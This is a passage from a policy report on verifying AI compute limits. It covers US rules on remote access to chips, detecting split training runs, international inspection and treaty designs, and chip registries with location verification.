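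National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, that many chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, or about 2.6% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A provider can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between linked data centers, because these count together. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

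The rule brings in KYC indirectly. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and their owners, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. But neither the exporter nor the data center has to report a training run. The license requirement depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it can use, and a provider can know both without watching the computation. Certain commercial recommendation systems are exempt unless they incorporate generative models, and this exemption does depend on the work itself. To apply it, a data center has to trust the customer's description or find a way to check it.

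The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority, and notes that BIS had itself advocated a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act. That bill would let BIS license remote access and penalize violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it as of November 17, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. If the Senate doesn't act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will have to be reintroduced. IAPS's *Remote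 Access Security Act (RASA)* criticizes the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would make more direct use of what providers know. Two members of the House introduced it on June 26, 2026, and it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would help a provider that already has suspicions and wants to share them, but would do little about one that prefers to keep a large customer.

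### Customers who use several providers

A customer might try to stay below a threshold by dividing one training run among several accounts or companies, so that each provider sees only a part. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up a bank deposit to avoid a reporting requirement.

RAND, a US research organization, studied the problem in 2025 with a game-theoretic model, in which opponents make choices in anticipation of each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the study's finding that a customer could theoretically hide the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, by dividing its 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP into 58 pieces of 10²² each. Each piece would need only about three H100s for 100 days, so it would look like any other small rental.

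The result is less worrying for the runs that most laws cover. If a customer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 58 equal pieces, each would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and need about 500 H100s for 100 days. A provider could reasonably be expected to notice a contract that large, but it's possible that no one would connect it with the other 57.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that someone could. They did not test their method on real workloads. Instead, they listed the ways a customer might split or disguise a run, designed a procedure to detect them, and reasoned through whether it would work in each case. They make five assumptions:

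- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
- Each provider can record the chips, duration, network speeds and data traffic of every job without reading the customer's data.
- Each provider verifies its customers' identities.
- Providers share information about large jobs with one another or with a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names if necessary.
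- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

Their procedure first flags any job that exceeds a limit on total compute, speed or network bandwidth. For total compute they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 2023 US threshold, to catch the pieces of a larger run. The procedure then adds together each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another, or at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is too high, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

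Seferis and Fist conclude that running the pieces in sequence doesn't help the customer, because the procedure adds them up. Disguising the work doesn't help at the flagging stage either, because a customer can add fake activity to a training run but can't reduce the computation the run needs. Pieces that run simultaneously have to exchange updates, which produces heavy, regular traffic between providers. Seferis and Fist admit that the method would fail if developers learn to train frontier models in separate pieces that exchange almost no data.

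This method would produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want a speed limit so low that a frontier model would take three to four years to train beneath it. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 1.06 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the combined 16-bit speed of some 1,070 H100s. Any customer with more than that would face inspection, including many who only run models for their users. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms because they expect few companies to be involved, but a limit of about 1,000 chips would cover far more companies than those training frontier models.

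*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the defense fails if customers can disguise training as something else. This objection applies only to the inspection of flagged jobs, when someone has to decide whether a job was training or a large inference service. The initial flags depend on totals, so they would catch a disguised run too.

The assumptions about identity and information sharing are the more doubtful ones. The procedure adds up jobs by customer, so it works only if providers can tell when several accounts belong to the same developer. Identity is also the information that customers can most easily falsify. Providers would have to share information as well, because each would otherwise see only its own part of the run. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers do this only in part today and that the main obstacle is political, because the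 United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

### Private data centers, foreign providers and privacy

Heim and colleagues propose that when a developer owns its data centers, the rules treat its internal computing division as a provider, so that the developer can't escape them by declining to call itself a customer. This would produce useful records, but the company would again be reporting on itself. Close partnerships also weaken a provider's independence, because a provider with a stake in its customer's success has less reason to report that customer. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

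A developer facing strict checks in one country can rent chips in another, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. The 2026 US rule is a partial substitute because it covers American-controlled chips in foreign data centers, but it doesn't cover providers whose chips fall outside US jurisdiction. It also depends on foreign companies knowing and disclosing who their customers are. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips.

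Chip sellers can also apply pressure. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that NVIDIA has indicated it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. To enforce that condition, NVIDIA would have to find out who rents its customers' chips.

Privacy is the main objection. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics have judged KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules. Businesses also keep trade secrets on rented machines and may not want their provider to monitor them for a government. Heim and colleagues respond that the checks would apply only to the few customers who rent enormous amounts of compute, and would use information providers already hold, without inspecting anyone's code or data. This answer is convincing for chip counts and hours, which appear on the bill anyway, but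 weaker for detailed measurements of each chip, some of which Heim and colleagues concede could reveal details of a customer's data.

Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually reduce the conflict. Some chips, including the H100, have a protected mode in which a customer can prove chosen facts about a job while keeping the rest secret. A developer could, for instance, prove that it had run a required safety test without showing the provider its model. But nobody had fully validated this use in commercial data centers when they wrote, and it requires the customer's cooperation.

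## International agreements that limit or declare training runs

A regulator can subpoena a company, and a cloud provider can read its own billing records, but neither can do much about a training run in a rival state. If the United States and China agreed to limit large runs, or to declare them in advance, each government would have to check the other. A government could also cheat more capably than any company, because it can build its own facilities, order several companies to cooperate and use its security services to keep employees quiet.

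No agreement of this kind exists. Researchers have designed several anyway, and some of the designs would give foreign inspectors access to individual chips.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

Shavit worked out one of the earliest detailed schemes in 2023. In a large run, each chip holds a part of the model's weights in its memory. If every chip keeps a record of those weights, inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip. The scheme has five steps:

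1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights just before each copy.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, a short string that no other data would produce in practice. It keeps the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
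3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the developer's stock, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors re-run short segments of it to see whether the results roughly match. If they do, the transcript gives them the run's total compute, data and methods.

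The re-running takes place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection, so the developer can prove its account without handing over the model. The inspectors may work for a domestic regulator, a foreign government or an international body. All of them depend on chip designers to install trustworthy firmware, and on the countries that make chips to keep a registry of who owns each chip.

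The number of chips to inspect follows from simple probability. Let q be the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, and r the chance that a participating chip saved at least one copy during the inspection period. The chance of catching the run is at least p if the number of inspected chips, s, satisfies

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × r).

Shavit assumes one copy every ten days on average, which makes r about 95% over 30 days. Suppose a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run. Inspectors would have to check 242 chips to have a 90% chance of catching it. If the same 1,000 chips were part of a stock of 10 million, inspectors would have to check about 24,000.

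Shavit applied this method to the whole world, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere within 30 days of its end, again with 90% probability, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. That would take 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. For a fixed threshold, the number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's total computing power, so ten times as much computing power would require about 2,300.

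Shavit promises to catch only training runs that reach at least twice the threshold. A copy of the weights saved before a run crossed the threshold doesn't prove that it went on to cross it, since the developer could have stopped there.

The fifth step is the least certain. Researchers have produced false transcripts that pass the original check, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. A state might be willing to spend more on forging a transcript than the run cost. The scheme also has trouble with chips that do other work, such as climate modeling, because the firmware cannot easily detect whether a chip is training a model. Until someone solves this, owners would have to exempt some of their chips, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest.

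### What a state can check without permission

Shavit's scheme requires a great deal of cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each needs.

| What the other side must accept | Methods | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Undeclared data centers, unusual power use, large purchases of chips |
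| Visits by inspectors | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The size of a site, the number of chips made, developers' records and code |
| Rules on chip design | Chips that report their location; chips that report forbidden uses | Where chips are and whether they are breaking the rules |

A government could start using the first group of methods right away, and most governments have long used such methods in other fields. The US State Department, for example, already checks how foreign buyers use American military technology. But these methods mostly find buildings and purchases. Wasil and colleagues think an observer could roughly estimate a site's FLOP from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to notice large violations. They also list a way to evade each method. A state could build its data center inside a power plant, buy through shell companies,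 make its own chips or keep its organization small.

Wasil and colleagues expect that inspectors at a data center could detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Without logs, inspectors can count the chips but can't see how they were used before the visit. Whistleblowing requires more cooperation from the state than its place in the table suggests, because a determined state could stop employees from contacting a foreign authority. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose regular in-person interviews, which the state would have to allow.

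Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about inspectors, arguing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, the rough location of future chips could be verified by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. Inspectors could do much the same job now by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

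An operator could show that a known site had not carried out a large training run by keeping a register of the chips' work, letting inspectors verify it, and showing that the unexplained computing time was too short for a violation. An auditor could make the same comparison inside a single company, but a low compute threshold would require much more complete records. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so an operator would have to account for 97% of that to rule out one secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

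A state that breaks an agreement would probably do so secretly, perhaps by spreading a training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor data centers with only a few thousand chips. One remedy they favor is limiting the data connection into and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users in text but couldn't efficiently join a larger training run. They conclude that verification is likely feasible even at short notice if governments want it badly enough, although the vast majority of the methods they review need years of development.

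### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher later helped to draft a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The researchers fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task would cause human extinction, and they want to halt progress toward it for as long as the danger lasts, potentially for decades. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also proposed a global cap and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons, but the MIRI draft has more detail on how to enforce one.

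The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would prevent developers from training similar models. People could keep using existing models.

The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and small companies. At 40% utilization, a single cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, too long for a forbidden run to be practical. Its owner could still cross the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP without approval in about 18 days.

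Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors with continuous physical access would check whether the chips were training models or running them. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could verify compliance independently.

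Finding the old chips is the most laborious part. Scher and colleagues argue that it is necessary even if new chips soon make up most of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Asking owners to volunteer their chips wouldn't be enough, because each side would assume the other was holding some back.

The draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a cluster 27 times smaller could achieve the same result after three years, so a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one to stay as strict. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and possibly infeasible. They would rather stop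 the research that makes training more efficient, and verify this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the US lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They judge these risks smaller than those of an uncontrolled race, which could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and propose to work towards it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and build confidence.

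### Known data centers and hidden ones

A state doesn't have to accept MIRI's aims to need some of the same checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, ask what one state would have to establish about another under almost any rule on large-scale AI. By large-scale they mean the work of thousands of advanced chips over several months. Developers and chip owners would first declare their clusters and what they use them for, under technical protections for their secrets. A state could then cheat in four ways:

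- It could describe a declared run falsely.
- It could describe the run truthfully but break the rules, hoping that nobody notices.
- It could use a known data center for work that it has not declared.
- It could use a hidden data center, or a large number of chips scattered over many places.

The last two call for very different kinds of observation. At a known data center, inspectors know where to put their instruments and have to find out whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips have done. With a hidden data center, they must either find the site or show that no large group of chips is missing. The two cases can overlap, because a state could install an undeclared cluster in a back room of a declared building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of a data center during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

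A sensible party that plans to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of undeclared training runs at known sites but only 30% at hidden ones. The party would build a hidden site, so the 90% detection rate at known sites would hardly matter.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each a set of similar methods. If fully developed, any one layer could deal with all four kinds of cheating by itself, so using several would provide backup.

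| Layer | What it observes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed record of its work | Present chips are probably hackable and may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Imprecise, with technical problems still unsolved |
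| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to reveal | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in their answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Adversarial, and hard for other countries to check |

The three technical layers would deal with hidden data centers indirectly. Inspectors could track chips from the factory onward, or manufacturers could build chips and servers that block forbidden computations.

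The other three layers rely on the fact that a large project needs many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff; Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. Inspectors would meet employees regularly and ask only questions from a narrow, agreed list, to avoid exposing trade secrets. Because all employees would attend these meetings, a whistleblower would not stand out by asking for one. Countries can also use their national intelligence services without the other side's consent. Those with weak services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has its own reasons to do so.

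Counting six layers overstates how independent these three are. If a state confines a secret run to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, they are less likely to come forward, slip up in an interview or talk to a spy. Baker and colleagues recognize this danger, and also expect AI to reduce the number of people such a project needs.

Baker and colleagues list satellite images as one of 15 supplementary methods, rather than as a layer, because these methods either cover too little or can clearly be evaded even when the observer does everything right. A state could build a data center underground, underwater or in disguise, and images of a known site don't show what its chips are doing. Images are mainly useful because they make hiding harder. For example, few companies have built an underwater data center, so a state that hired one would create new potential witnesses outside its own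 circle.

### How much doubt is acceptable

None of these methods would give certainty, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and only an on-site inspection could settle some cases. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides also had other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that required inspections.

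Mark Daley (2026), a professor at Canada's Western University, recalls this episode in War on the Rocks. He points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a seismologist.

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Both could keep developing AI without being taken by surprise. Laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would still have to agree on what size of undeclared run the secretariat must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly.

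By Shavit's formula, a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP required 232 inspectors. On the same assumptions, a 99% chance would require 464, and a 50% chance only about 70. Governments would still have to judge whether a one-in-ten chance of missing a run is tolerable. That depends on how much damage they think one secret run could do, and on how strongly the risk of exposure would deter the other side.

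Opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt about detection to argue against it. During the nuclear test-ban debate, scientists found that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. According to Daley, opponents of the ban could choose the assumptions most favorable to the cheat and declare any remaining risk unacceptable, while supporters could stress how difficult the method would be to carry out. He expects the same argument over AI, where a critic can always describe another way to hide a run.

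Speed matters as much as reliability. Daley says that inspectors who discover a run only after the developer has finished and copied the model can inform others but not warn them. Shavit's figures allow inspectors 30 days after the run ends, which is too late by this standard. To fix this, Shavit suggests setting the inspectors' target at a fraction of the real threshold and inspecting chips continuously, but a lower target requires more inspections, which raises the cost again.

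### Too intrusive, or too early?

More inspection also means more opportunity for spying. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how arms control becomes harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Daley borrows their comparison between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no other purpose, so a state can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who visits may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

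Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs. An inspector who checks whether a run stayed below a threshold might also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. A state that fears this will provide less data. Its rival will then be less certain and demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid. Better analysis software doesn't necessarily help, because if it is good at detecting forbidden runs, it is also good at extracting secrets from harmless records.

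Both Shavit and Baker et al. propose using trusted clusters and encryption to limit what inspectors learn to little more than a yes or no. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to verify exactly what an inspector collected and kept, and he thinks it is unproven that any system could guarantee this against a rival state. His doubts seem justified for now, since nobody has tested a full system under those conditions.

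Other critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. An analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defense think tank, argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. On this view, a restriction that slows everyone else while China tries to speed up benefits China.

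This is a serious objection to a cap, because a count of chips doesn't show what a country's AI can do, and each side would give up something valuable while relying on imperfect checks. It is a weaker objection to a duty to declare, which leaves both countries free to continue. But Daley concedes that even under such a duty, a country that expects to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one has little reason to warn its rival.

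Much of the technology is also immature. Baker and colleagues report that hardware security has a mixed record at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If existing AI chips proved too easy to tamper with, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors avoid the worst of this problem, but precise measurements might require a sensor for nearly every chip, which would mean millions of devices that nobody has yet manufactured for the purpose.

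The best argument for the schemes is that governments need not wait for all of this. Interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work already have long histories in other fields, and inspectors can count chips and install cameras with existing equipment. These methods work best on large projects, because those involve more people and chips. They therefore suit an agreement to declare runs above 10²⁶ FLOP better than they suit MIRI's draft. Runs of that size would normally use tens of thousands of H100s, while MIRI's draft would require inspectors to account for groups as small as 17.

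Joint testing of verification methods could begin before any agreement. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable and recommends short, repeated trials by laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and government agencies. The trials would measure what each method detects, how quickly it does so and what secrets it leaks.

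### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026, the AI industry's leaders joined researchers in discussing limits on AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The first is a potentially good means of verification, since an evaluator inside a company could see a training run directly. Anthropic committed to this step, and OpenAI promised to match it. But an evaluator whom Anthropic has admitted can reassure the Chinese government only if that government trusts the evaluator, and can tell the US government nothing about a laboratory in China.

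Employees of AI companies also published an open letter asking governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded on behalf of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harms, but they want the government to be able to pace development if necessary. Their seven areas for action include speeding up the development of verification technology, so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements, and diplomacy that keeps international cooperation possible.

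Fist and colleagues prefer a form of pacing that would be hard to observe from outside. It would apply once AI systems had automated AI research to a dangerous degree, and would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. A company could comply or not with the same chips, buildings and power consumption, so an observer would learn nothing from counting its chips and little even from a correct FLOP total for each training run. The observer would have to know what the research was about. Fist and colleagues recommend that companies disclose more about how far they have automated their research and how they manage the risks, which again depends on the developer's own account.

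After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither is a means of verification. Through an incident channel, each government learns only what the other chooses to report, so a state could conceal a training run by not reporting it. The two sides could, however, use the dialogue to negotiate the joint trials that Daley recommends, and eventually the number of inspections each would accept.

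## Tracking chips instead of looking for training runs

Most schemes for inspecting data centers assume that the inspectors already have a list of chips. In Shavit's proposal, inspectors choose chips at random from a known stock, and MIRI's draft treaty would move nearly all chips into monitored sites. No complete list exists, and some researchers think governments should start by compiling one, because an authority that tracked every AI chip from the factory to the scrapyard would have much less need to search for hidden buildings or training runs.

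### Why chips might be easier to follow

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips in an appendix, "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". Their main reason is that a state could probably hide the data centers it used for a forbidden training run. If it spread the run over sites with 5,000 H100s each, every site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, so a state with a similar fleet might not need the public grid. Liquid cooling equipment could reveal a site, but some H100s are air-cooled. Each site would also need less power as chips became more efficient.

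This argument depends on developers being able to train large models across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart accept that searching for data centers might work if the runs of concern needed more than 50,000 chips in one place.

They also think that a requirement to declare data centers would cover too much. In 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to non-AI computing, though that share has probably fallen since. A rule for every site above 5 MW would include some that run classified government networks, where states would resist inspections. Inspectors would mainly look for AI chips anyway.

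The chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain bottlenecks, finds that 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication is in Taiwan and that one firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor in an AI chip.

An inspector might do better to count chips during advanced packaging, when manufacturers join the processor to its high-bandwidth memory. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video generation, reports that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. Most of a packaging plant's output would therefore be relevant, while inspectors at a logic plant would have to pick out AI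 processors from a much larger number of other chips.

A state would also struggle to build a secret supply chain quickly. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold. It warns that a manufacturing method that didn't need today's enormous plants would remove this advantage, but calls this possibility speculative.

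Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both data centers and chips. They think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for a domestic regulator, whose adversaries are companies rather than states.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry is a record of who holds which AI chips and where. In Scher and Thiergart's version, data center operators register their chips with a central regulator and report the new owner after each sale. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. Between visits, cameras and perimeter controls make it harder to remove chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the registry as highly feasible within a year if governments are willing to grant the access it requires.

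The regulator can also compare chip owners' reports with sellers' records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors, with international inspectors checking only a sample. They expect this to help detect secret government projects too, since even a classified program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point.

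Random sampling works well for registered chips, but it can't detect chips that were never registered. Suppose an operator registered 100,000 chips and then secretly moved 2,900 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who asked to see 79 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was missing. If the operator had registered 1 million chips and moved the same number, inspectors would have to ask for 793 to have the same chance.

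The regulator also has to decide what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the US export-control definition, which officials have already had to revise as chips changed. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that common measures such as FLOP/s and bandwidth give theoretical maximums and become harder to compare as chip designs diversify. A registry can list each chip model separately, but someone still has to convert the list into computing capacity.

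Location verification is a way to check on a chip between visits. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of t seconds limits the chip's distance to

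d ≤ 200,000 km/s × t ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply to a signal arrives after 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km from the sender. It is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. An owner can slow the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer.

The method is therefore better at ruling out countries than at finding a chip's exact location. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place the chip less than 1,000 km from the server and rule out China. Replies have to be much faster to rule out a country just across a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in little more than a millisecond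 to rule out China.

The check depends on the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. If an owner extracted the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable state, and they expect a more secure chip to take at least two years to develop. A faster option is to attach a secure processor to existing chips and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with the enclosure. That might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, but technicians would need access to every chip, so the authority would have to find the chips first.

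A chip that stops responding may be broken, unplugged or in another country. Someone would still have to visit the site to find out which.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's tracking software

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on what that version required. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a press release from a congressional committee, says that it required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that it required neither location tracking nor a remote off switch, and accepted companies' existing security practices.

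By November, the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defense bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. On December 3, the last congressional leader whose approval the Act needed agreed to keep it in the final bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

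Eastland reports that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. If the final rules allow either, a company might comply with serial numbers and audits, without timing a signal. The requirement covers only exports, so it would not create a registry of chips in American data centers.

An industry group that NVIDIA belonged to had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On November 30, however, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Earlier that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) had described a narrower requirement, for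 Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official NVIDIA partners. At that time, NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The customer can then show US export officials what chips it has and where they are. The program supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the later Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but it cryptographically confirms that the hardware is genuine only for the later two. NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but has not said when the new requirement takes effect or how auditors will verify locations.

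The program is useful for a customer that wants to prove its honesty. A smuggler can choose not to install it, though NVIDIA may then notice that chips it sold have never sent any data. The data goes to NVIDIA and, through audits, to the US government, so China would have little reason to accept it as proof of anything. It also doesn't show who is using a chip remotely.

### How complete a registry must be

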